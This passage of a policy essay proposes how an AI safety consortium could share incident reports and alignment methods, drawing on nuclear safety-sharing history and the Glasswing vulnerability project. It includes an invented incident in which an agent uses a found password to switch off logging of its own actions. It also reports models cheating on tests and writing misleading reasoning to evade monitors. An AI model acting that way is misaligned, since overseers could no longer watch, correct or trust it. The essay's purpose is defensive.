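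VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) records that publicly listed findings rose from 2,736 on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November. Many of the reports were therefore less than two months old, and the convention is to allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. But only 15 more findings were marked as fixed in the same period, so there was little progress on the older reports either. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws still had no patch.

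The main bottleneck in fixing flaws seems to be people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Checking reports also takes time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published ones, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision.

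Better checking before reporting may help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller effort that has reported 120 flaws, each with a reproducible demonstration, in 15 open-source projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. The two efforts also differ in other ways, including the number and kind of projects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A consortium could easily make the same mistake with security advice. If a recipient can carry out five recommendations a month and receives twelve, it will have 84 waiting after a year. If it works through them in order, the next urgent one will wait about 17 months. The consortium should send a short, ranked list and help pay for the staff who act on it. It should also measure its progress by how many recommendations recipients carry out, not how many it sends.

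### What an incident report should contain

A useful incident report needs enough detail for readers to judge whether the same thing could happen to them:

- The system and its setting: which model was involved, what it was doing, and which tools and permissions it had.
- The sequence of events, with times, including how long the problem lasted before anyone noticed.
- Actual harm, and the harm that could plausibly have followed.
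- Which safeguards failed, and which one finally worked.
- The likely cause, how confident the investigators are, and what they still don't know.
- The repair, and evidence that it works.
- A test that other developers can run to check for the same problem.
- The severity, and who judged it.

The last field matters because assessors disagree about severity. VulnCheck cites an analysis, repeated by Cornelißen, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Anthropic's ledger records separate ratings from Claude, the outside security firm and the maintainer. An AI incident register should do the same, since a developer may understate the severity of its own failures and a competitor may overstate it.

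### Why near misses belong in the record

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so developers can learn from them sooner. Suppose ten developers each have a particular kind of near miss once every three years on average, and there is one accident for every 50 of these near misses. The average wait for the first report will be about 15 years if the developers share only accidents, but less than four months if they share near misses.

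In a well-known example from the nuclear industry, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning didn't reach other plants in time. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

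Near-miss counts are imperfect evidence because they depend heavily on how willing people are to report. A recipient that files 30 reports a year may be safer than one that files none. If the readiness test simply penalised near misses, recipients would quickly stop reporting them.

### Why developers withhold incidents

Incident reports can reveal weaknesses to attackers, trade secrets to competitors and evidence to people who want to sue. They can also contain customers' private data. Early reports are often wrong, which makes lawyers and managers want to wait before sharing them.

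Project Glasswing met some of this resistance. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that partners initially asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that they could share important information more widely. Publishing its findings also gave Anthropic's critics more to work with than publishing nothing would have. VulnCheck used the company's own ledger to call the project a failure. The security expert Bruce Schneier still complained that Anthropic had withheld too many details, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he called its reliance on trust "a big problem".

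NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation workers and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. A consortium could offer AI developers similar protection for prompt, honest reports, and impose heavy penalties for concealment. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate violations, because a developer could then break a rule and report itself to escape punishment.

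### Existing reporting channels

Developers already have several ways to report incidents:

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, voluntarily | Other members | None in law |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
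| California's frontier AI law | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed it | Other signatories | None |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Of the four arrangements, this is the closest to what a new developer needs, because the recipients build similar systems. But a developer outside the forum learns only what its members decide to publish.

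The legal duties are firmer but cover different events. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of its weights. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which can include a near miss. Reports under both laws go mainly to governments. California will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, but these may be too general to help engineers fix problems.

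In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, from the news site The Next Web, reports that the call sets no deadlines. Cross-border alerts would help a consortium's recipients, but signatories can take as long as they like to send them.

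### How nuclear operators share events

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has a more complete system. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and the companies that run the world's commercial reactors belong to it. In outline, it works like this:

1. A plant investigates an event, including many that caused no harm, and reports it to one of WANO's regional centres.
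2. WANO's staff check the report and share it with other members.
3. The staff look for patterns across plants. When a problem seems important enough, they write a report with recommendations for every operator.
4. Teams of experts from other operators visit each plant, observe its work and check whether it has acted on the recommendations.

The visits address the problem Project Glasswing faced, because visitors find out whether recipients have used what they received. Visitors also see problems at other plants that they can look for at their own.

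WANO shares detailed reports only with its members, which makes operators more willing to be frank but means the public has to trust them. WANO can't fine or close a plant, but it works alongside national regulators that can.

AI developers may be harder to bring together than nuclear operators, many of which sell electricity in separate markets and gain little from one another's mistakes. AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide. But, like aircraft manufacturers, they all stand to lose if one company's accident damages public confidence. A consortium could also make membership a condition of capability rights, which would give developers a reason to join before they have an accident.

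### Warning people without supplying a method

Some incidents are dangerous to describe even to other developers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and the companies had told the US government first.

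The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They urged people to switch to those standards, and brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and said they wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They also added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

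That last step matters because a warning also helps attackers, who learn that a weakness exists and that a search for it could succeed. The companies' assurance about post-quantum standards narrows the search further, though defenders need it to know which standards to adopt. Withholding the timing may help hide how difficult the discoveries were.

The vagueness caused problems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes the confusion. Three US agencies had said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but on the same day one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Bitcoin depends on cryptography that might be affected, and by 5 December its price was more than 25% below its level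 on the day before the government's warning. It rose by about 3% within three minutes of the companies' statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic is an expensive way to carry out major computer upgrades. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for it instead of the NSA. Briefing more people makes a leak more likely, but a few trusted outsiders could tell operators how worried to be without explaining the weakness.

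The companies could withhold so much because replacement encryption already existed, and an operator can switch to it without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. Many AI failures have no ready replacement to switch to. If a consortium warned only that some models hid their mistakes in some situations, recipients couldn't test for the problem or know if they had fixed it. In that case, the consortium could run the test on recipients' models and give them the results without revealing how the test works.

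### One incident for three audiences

In an invented incident, an AI agent at a developer's data centre turns off the recording of its own actions. Nobody is hurt, but it could have done serious damage unobserved. The consortium's investigators need the full record:

> At 02:14 on 3 March, an agent doing routine software maintenance found a password in an old backup file. At 02:16 it used the password to turn off the recording of its actions, then continued its assigned work. An engineer noticed the missing records at 03:03 and stopped the agent. Network logs show no data leaving the building. The alarm for missing records, which checks only every two hours at fixed times, didn't sound. The agent turned off recording in three of ten repeats in a sandbox. The developer has cancelled the password and moved the records to a separate system. It doesn't know why the agent acted as it did. The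 attached files contain the agent's instructions, the backup file's location, the commands the agent used and a script for repeating the incident.

Other developers that the consortium has vetted need to find out whether their own agents could do the same:

> An agent with maintenance access found a stored password and used it to turn off logging of its actions for 47 minutes. The developer has found no harm or loss of data. The agent did the same in three of ten repeat runs, and the cause is unknown. Developers should remove passwords from files that agents can read, keep logs on a system that agents can't change, and monitor continuously for missing logs. The consortium can test other developers' agents for this behaviour on request.

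The public mainly needs to know how serious the incident was and what will happen next:

> In March, an AI system at a data centre turned off a safety record for 47 minutes before staff stopped it. The developer has found no harm and no sign that data left the building. It has closed the security gap the system used, but doesn't yet know why the system did this. The public doesn't need to do anything. The consortium will publish its next findings by 1 June.

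The second version leaves out the script, the commands and the weakness in the alarm because they would help someone deliberately make an agent do this. It keeps the result of the repeats, because three out of ten suggests that the first incident wasn't a fluke. All three versions give the same account of the harm and state that the cause is unknown, so readers who compare them won't find the kind of contradiction that appeared on 2 December.

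The consortium could also let people check later that nobody had rewritten the full record. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how the company does this for software flaws. Before it tells a maintainer about a flaw, it publishes a hash of the details, which is a fixed-length code calculated from a document. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and it is practically impossible to work out the document from the code. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it names the software and type of flaw, and usually publishes the document so that anyone can recalculate the hash.

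For AI incidents, the consortium could publish a hash of the full record alongside the public version, then release the full record once developers had fixed the problem. If the record was short and predictable, someone might guess its wording and confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it would prevent this.

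## Getting the knowledge across

Developers can learn what went wrong elsewhere from an incident report, and the steps of an alignment method from a manual, but still may be unable to do the work themselves. Engineers also rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together rather than from documents. For example, someone who has trained many models may suspect faulty data from an odd bend in a chart but be unable to write down a rule for spotting it.

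In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using written sources alone. All the successful laboratories had personal contact with people who had already built the laser, and some laboratories failed even with that contact.

The closest evidence on sharing safety technology with rivals comes from nuclear weapons. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied four cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power prevent accidental or unauthorised explosions.

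### Coded locks and environmental sensors

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon can't explode without the right code, which political leaders withhold until they decide to use the weapon. A thief or rogue officer who has the weapon therefore can't fire it. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it kept many weapons at allied bases in Europe.

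The first PALs were fairly simple combination locks. Designers put later ones deep inside the warhead and made them disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows ten attempts, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

An environmental sensing device checks that the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of real use. A missile warhead might have to undergo the acceleration of a launch for a set time before its firing circuit can close. A warhead that falls off a lorry, or that a thief tries to set off in a warehouse, doesn't undergo that acceleration.

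The basic idea of a PAL is easy to share. The economist Thomas Schelling said that a 12-year-old who had the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes. A modern PAL or sensor is much harder to share. Its security depends on how it fits into the warhead, so an engineer can't explain its security without also explaining part of the warhead.

### Four American decisions

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly for Soviet readers. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is hard to establish how much the speech contributed.

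Danny Stillman of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory recalled that Chinese scientists asked for help with older types of PAL in the early 1990s, but the United States never gave it. US officials were unsure how to explain PALs without revealing too much about US warheads, and Ding argues that the two sides' engineers had too little shared experience to solve this problem. Clyde Layne of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, said the Chinese scientists had confused PALs with a different technique.

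*No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times account of two debates in Washington over sharing permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan, one after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and one after the attacks of September 2001. Government scientists mostly favoured sharing PALs, but State Department officials and others ruled that it would be illegal. Some officials also feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. The United States reportedly still spent $100 million on simpler help, which according to the Center for American Progress included intruder alarms, fencing, night-vision goggles and helicopters.

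**Russia, 1994–2007** After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together, and in December 1994 their governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. American engineers helped their Russian counterparts develop TOBOS, an automated system that monitors the location and condition of nuclear weapons across several sites. Because its sensors connect to the warheads, the work came close to secret designs.

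| Case | What the United States considered sharing | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Coded locks, including older ones | Some, but under tight government control | Refused |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern coded locks | Very little | Refused, though simpler equipment went ahead |
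| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex monitoring and security systems | Close, over many years | Shared |

Ding concludes that a government can share a simple safety device by publishing the idea, but that sharing a complex one requires engineers who already know and trust one another. People on both sides of the Russian exchange agree that trust was necessary. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, call personal relationships integral to the cooperation.

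### Does contact between engineers explain the outcomes?

Motive alone can't explain which countries the United States helped, because it had a strong reason to help in every case. That reason was arguably strongest in Pakistan after September 2001, when many American experts thought terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon, but the United States still refused to share PALs.

The law explains more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make nuclear weapons. Pakistan counts as one of those other countries because it first tested a weapon after 1967, but the treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, so this rule seems a poor reason for refusing China. American law also restricts sharing secret weapon designs with anyone, but officials found lawful ways to help Russia and arguably lawful ways to help France. Legal objections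 may therefore have mattered most where officials already had other doubts.

A third explanation is the recipient's military posture. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American policymakers feared PALs would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles is fairly safe from a hasty or unauthorised launch. If locks made its leaders confident enough to put the two together, the total risk could rise, as it can when an AI developer responds to a safety method by building a more dangerous system. Russia in the 1990s already had many missiles on alert, so it had less room to raise its readiness. The explanation doesn't fit the early 1960s well, because the Soviet Union generally stored its warheads separately then and the United States told it about the locks anyway.

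The main weakness in Ding's evidence is that both successes involved Moscow. By 1994 Russia had inherited the results of 715 nuclear tests. The United States had conducted 1,054, and China had conducted about 45 by the time it stopped testing. American engineers could be more open with Russians partly because the Russians had less to learn from them. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of Russia's experience from the effect of personal contact.

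The China case is also less tidy than it looks. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, gives an insider's account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and favoured the exchanges, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he adds several facts that matter here:

- China asked for help with PALs as early as the first half of the 1980s, through Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who visited its nuclear test site. The US Department of Energy refused, citing the treaty.
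- Contact was considerable. Five leading Chinese weapons scientists visited Los Alamos in 1988, Americans toured the Chinese test site in 1990, and Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in 1994.
- Washington then put the exchange under a committee of officials from six government bodies and limited it mostly to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. The laboratories lost their ties with the Chinese weapons designers as a result.

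The lack of close contact was therefore a cause of failure, but it was itself partly a result of political reluctance. The refusal to share old PALs also suggests this reluctance. They were simple enough to explain without much contact, so by Ding's own reasoning the United States could have shared them if it had wanted to.

Ding's thesis seems sound on what it takes to teach a complex technology once a government has decided to help, but it is weaker on why governments decide to help. Well before the opening, a consortium would need to get its members' legal consent to the safety transfer and introduce its engineers to the recipients' engineers.

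### Helping without revealing a design

American officials partly got round the secrecy problem when they helped France improve its nuclear forces in the 1970s. Under "negative guidance", French scientists described their plans, and Americans told them whether they were on the right track without describing American designs. The programme began in 1970–71, according to History News Network, and the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed it in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, Ullman wrote that the exchanges mostly avoided weapon design so as not to break American law, whereas the United States and Britain routinely shared designs.

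The engineers working on TOBOS did something similar. When a Russian team proposed an approach that the Americans knew would fail, the Americans could say so without explaining what they had built instead. This takes more mutual understanding than handing over a blueprint, because the helper has to understand the proposal well enough to judge it, and the recipient has to believe a "no" that comes without an explanation.

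A consortium could use negative guidance for alignment methods that it wants to hold back until the opening. Suppose a recipient has three ideas for training a model to admit its mistakes. The consortium's engineers know that one of these ideas works on small models but teaches larger ones to confess to trivial mistakes and hide serious ones. They could warn the recipient against that idea without revealing their own method.

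Negative guidance still reveals information. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions can identify one design among about a million (2²⁰). Real questions are less efficient, but a patient recipient could reconstruct much of a method. The consortium should keep a single record of all questions from each recipient and its staff, because several engineers might each answer a harmless question and together reveal the design.

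American and Russian scientists also developed a machine, called an information barrier, that let inspectors confirm a container held weapons-grade plutonium without learning secrets about the warhead. The full measurements would have revealed those secrets, so the machine took them behind shielding and displayed only "yes" or "no" to questions both sides had agreed on in advance. The scientists demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 2000. Neither country used it to verify a treaty, because relations worsened, but participants thought it worked. A consortium could check a recipient's model in much the same way, with a sealed computer that runs a secret test and shows only whether the model passed.

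### Why recipients distrust what they receive

Pakistan had its own objection to American PALs. According to the account Lewis quotes, Pakistani officials suspected that the locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Americans disable Pakistan's weapons. A country that depends on its weapons to deter an attack can't easily dismiss that possibility, even if it is unlikely.

AI developers would have similar worries about a consortium's tools. Test software could send a recipient's results, or even its model, to a member's intelligence agency. Trained models are even harder to trust, because nobody can reliably detect hidden behaviour by inspecting their weights. For example, a reward model from the consortium could give slightly higher scores to answers that favour one country, and the recipient might never notice.

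Cryptography offers a bad precedent and a good one. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a method for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency had helped to write. Researchers soon showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it could have kept a way to predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this deliberately. By contrast, NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open contest between 1997 and 2000. Anyone could submit a method, cryptographers around the world tried to break the entries, and two Belgians won. People in many countries trust the result because nothing in the design is hidden and they can write their own software for it.

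A consortium should therefore share designs that recipients can build themselves where possible, and otherwise let them inspect the code. Pakistan also seems to have preferred building its own system. The Center for American Progress reports that Pakistan denied receiving American PALs and insisted that it had developed its own.

Recipients are also suspicious of help that seems to benefit only one side. Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian nuclear official, said in a Center for Nonproliferation Studies round table (2023) that it was crucial for both countries to benefit from the warhead exchange, or there would be suspicion. A dispute over mutual benefit helped prevent full cooperation between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories from resuming. Hecker recounts that in the mid-2000s a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.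 The American official who wanted to resume the cooperation could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial".

A consortium could ask each recipient to contribute something useful from the start, such as incident records or tests in its own language, and could publicly credit the contribution.

### The same networks can leak

Ding points out that the personal networks that spread safety knowledge can also leak sensitive technology. Engineers who trust each other talk more freely, and the easiest way to explain why a safety device works is often to describe the system around it.

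Suspicion of a leak can end an exchange even if no leak happened. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained some classified information through espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs, not to copy American warheads. The panel also saw value in scientific contacts and urged a separate assessment of them. Hecker says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

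Some of what China learned through the exchanges was legal. Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were less interested in specific American secrets than in how American laboratories recruited people, chose problems, and checked computer codes against experiments. The Chinese scientists later rebuilt their weapons laboratory along similar lines. Hecker still believes the exchanges were right, partly because they let Americans see into a programme they otherwise knew little about.

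A visiting engineer who spends months with a team learns how it plans experiments and how it notices when a training run is going wrong. Those skills help people build powerful systems as well as safe ones. This kind of learning is a harder problem for a consortium than theft, and sorting documents into release groups does not prevent it.

To reduce the exposure, the consortium could have visitors work with its safety teams on older models, in a building away from its frontier projects. It could also copy a practice from Los Alamos, where in 2004 staff listed the likely benefits, risks and precautions for each proposed topic of cooperation with China. A record of what visitors saw and discussed would help the consortium investigate a leak. It would also help the consortium answer a false accusation, which the American laboratories struggled to do in 1999.

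Any teaching that works will transfer some skill, so the consortium has to rely on the ban to stop recipients from using that skill to build frontier systems too early.

### An AI equivalent of the coded lock

The history of PALs has encouraged people to look for an AI safety method that a leading country could share even with its rivals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that the two countries exchange best practices, including on alignment and keeping models within safe environments. Their discussions would be "parallel", meaning that neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's.

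RAND is more cautious, although it also takes PALs as its starting point. It recommends early contact with Chinese experts but thinks technical cooperation could help China build more capable AI. Even a purely protective method could make unreliable systems seem safe enough for military use. RAND prefers to discuss risk management protocols, incident reporting and the levels of capability that should cause alarm. It adds that the United States might learn from China, since all three of China's main AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

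RAND considers the objection that China's researchers would discover most of these methods anyway, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster. That is a good reason for caution between rivals who are both free to build. It applies less to a consortium whose recipients are under an effective ban, because they can't lawfully use the months they gain to reach the frontier.

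The comparison with PALs also has limits. An engineer can add a coded lock to a finished bomb design, and the lock does nothing to increase the bomb's explosive power, whereas alignment methods shape a model's whole training and some make the model more useful. The closest AI equivalent of a PAL may be much narrower, such as a hardware-enforced rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights.

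RAND's advice and Ding's findings are more compatible than they first appear. Protocols and incident reports are relatively safe to discuss, and the people who discuss them get to know one another. A consortium could start with these discussions, then move to technical work with recipients whose engineers it had come to know. If it never moved to technical work, recipients would have good procedures but no practice in aligning a model.

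Contacts between the United States and China are still at an early stage. TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the two countries planned to work together to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. This may be a good place to start, because neither government wants such groups to succeed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support achieves little without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise further work.

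Unofficial contacts can help when governments fall out. Official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security has stalled, but specialists from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss it. The meeting was part of a series that NTI, an American nonprofit working on nuclear and biological threats, has helped run since 2018. If a consortium's members quarrelled with a recipient's government, a similar series could keep engineers on both sides in touch until official work resumed.

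### Companies' reasons to keep safety research private

Much of a consortium's knowledge would probably come from companies, which already keep some safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, lists possible commercial reasons for this. A company may want customers to see its models as the safest, or hope to comply with a new law before its competitors can. It may also hide a method it considers too expensive to use, because publishing the method would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

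The post concedes that most unpublished work may have an ordinary explanation. Writing a good paper takes time, and many improvements seem too small to be worth one. The post's evidence is mainly press reports and individual accounts. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. A lead researcher at Anthropic said that colleagues were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

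Self-driving cars are a clearer example. In interviews for a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry said safety knowledge gave their companies a competitive edge, which made the companies reluctant to share crash data. Safety is a direct selling point for self-driving cars, and AI developers may become more secretive if their customers start to care about safety as much.

The post also notes that the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities once they arise. A new developer would need those methods most.

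A consortium could have the same incentives. Under Forethought's draft treaty, for example, companies could buy shares in the project, and those shares would probably lose value when new competitors entered. Shareholders would then have a reason to delay the teaching or leave out the best methods. The founding treaty could reduce this problem by setting dates for the teaching and giving independent auditors access to unpublished safety research. The auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and report only whether the consortium was withholding something without a good reason.

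### Competition law

Competition law is meant to stop companies from cooperating at their customers' expense, but it can also deter them from cooperating on safety. In the United States, antitrust violations can lead to large damages and sometimes prison. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of legal action may discourage AI companies from working together, even when the work would be lawful. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination they would permit. The same year, the American authorities withdrew the general guidelines that had covered collaboration between competitors since 2000.

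Some forms of cooperation carry more legal risk than others. Two companies that test each other's models for dangerous behaviour don't obviously harm customers. An agreement to pause development is riskier, because it restricts what the companies produce. Engineers could also get into legal trouble in an ordinary technical meeting if they mentioned prices, release dates or plans for buying chips.

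Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new laws that would protect defined kinds of safety work, based on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. A consortium could use these protections by setting the agenda of each exchange in advance and excluding commercial staff.

Competition law also affects who should grant permission. If established developers jointly decided which newcomers were safe enough to build frontier systems, they would be choosing their own competitors, and could reject a safe rival by claiming it was unsafe. Governments, or a body with no financial interest in the outcome, should decide instead.

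### Export controls

Governments can also prevent a transfer by restricting technology exports. AsiaOne reports that China's draft export controls would restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. The controls could also block tools that recipients need to repair their own systems.

The effect on a safety transfer would depend on the details of the rules. If they exempted technology already public, published papers and code could still cross borders freely. If they covered copies of a model but not remote access to it, a recipient could test a foreign model over the internet but might need a licence to receive a copy. Unpublished methods shared with vetted recipients would be the most likely to need approval.

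Staff exchanges can also count as exports. The United States generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even inside the country, as an export to that person's country. A consortium with engineers from a dozen countries could therefore need licences for conversations in its own offices. Its founding treaty should exempt the sharing of safety methods from members' export controls, or at least set a deadline for deciding each licence application, so that no member can block the teaching by failing to respond.

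### From documents to independent work

With those permissions in place, a consortium could teach a method in four steps:

1. Documents. The recipient gets a written description, code where possible, and a list of things that went wrong when the consortium used the method. It writes back with questions.
2. Joint work. Engineers from both sides apply the method to a small model, with the recipient's staff doing more of the work each time.
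3. Staff exchange. A few of the recipient's engineers join a safety team at the consortium, and some of the consortium's engineers work at the recipient.
4. Independent reproduction. The recipient obtains a known result without help, using its own staff and computers.

Each step also gives the consortium a chance to stop. If a recipient leaks documents, the consortium shouldn't invite its engineers to visit.

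The exchange has to last long enough for people to see problems come up and get solved. In 1981 China's vice premier asked the American physicist Louis Rosen how to catch up in science. As Hecker recounts, Rosen advised him to send bright young scientists to the best foreign laboratories for at least a year. A small group can be enough. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories to study methods for tracking nuclear material. They became the foundation of China's tracking system, beginning with its two nuclear power plants.

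Even a known result can be hard to reproduce. In a later study, Collins described a measurement by physicists in Moscow of how long a sapphire crystal could keep vibrating. Western laboratories failed to match the figure for about 20 years, and some scientists doubted it. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after the two teams had exchanged visits. The written account was correct, but it left out details of technique that the Moscow team hadn't realised were important.

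For AI, the consortium could use the data-filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. A recipient would build its own filter, train a small model on the filtered text, and test the model on questions about the removed subject. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. A model that has learned nothing about the subject should score about 25%, and chance alone would rarely take it outside 22% to 28%. If the recipient's model scores 34%, the filter has let through some text on the subject, apparently enough for the model to answer about 12% of the questions without guessing.

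That score alone doesn't mean the transfer has failed. The recipient may find that its keyword list was entirely in English while a fifth of its training text was in other languages, then fix the list and get the expected result. It would then have learned more than a recipient that succeeded on the first attempt by copying the consortium's settings. A recipient that can only ask the consortium for a better list hasn't learned how to use the tool it was given.

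Failed transfers tend to leave other signs:

- The recipient gets the right result only when the consortium's engineers are in the room.
- It can filter the subject it practised on, but not a new one.
- Its reports contain no failed attempts. Real experiments nearly always go wrong somewhere, so the recipient may have copied the expected figures.
- Its engineers use the right words for the wrong things, as Layne said the Chinese scientists did with PALs.
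- Its staff follow instructions that contain a deliberate mistake and don't notice. The consortium should use only harmless mistakes for this, and tell recipients beforehand that it sometimes does so.

A transfer can also fail later, when the people who learned the method leave. According to Nancy Prindle of Sandia, the Cultural Revolution had so disrupted science in China that the Chinese participants in the laboratory exchanges of 1997 and 1998 were all over 60 or under 30. China's weapons laboratory later set up its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Hecker says one of the school's purposes is to preserve tacit knowledge that the country can no longer renew through nuclear tests. A consortium could check for this loss by asking the recipient to reproduce a different result a year later, without anyone from the original team.

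## What recipients can still get wrong

A recipient that can reproduce the consortium's results without help may still build a dangerous system. This can happen in four ways, each requiring a different remedy.

| What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The method doesn't work well enough, even for the consortium | A model learns to cheat in ways its monitor can't detect | More research |
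| The recipient doesn't use the method | A developer skips two months of tests to launch before a rival | Enforcement |
| The system obeys someone with harmful aims | A government orders a reliable AI system to track its critics | Restrictions on users |
| The recipient's new system differs from the ones the consortium tested | A monitor reads a model's written reasoning, but the new model reasons without writing | Retesting |

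### Methods that don't work for their inventors

AI companies may already be building systems that they can't control. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer think the two companies can safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that recent advances had made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

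OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

The sources are anonymous and the report describes no test in detail, so outsiders can't tell how badly control failed. But neither reply disputes the main point, and Anthropic added that the hardest safety work was still ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the employees some support, reporting that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

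Mills describes two problems that make each other worse. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a capable model may learn to cheat on them. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models increasingly leave their reasoning out or write a misleading version of it.

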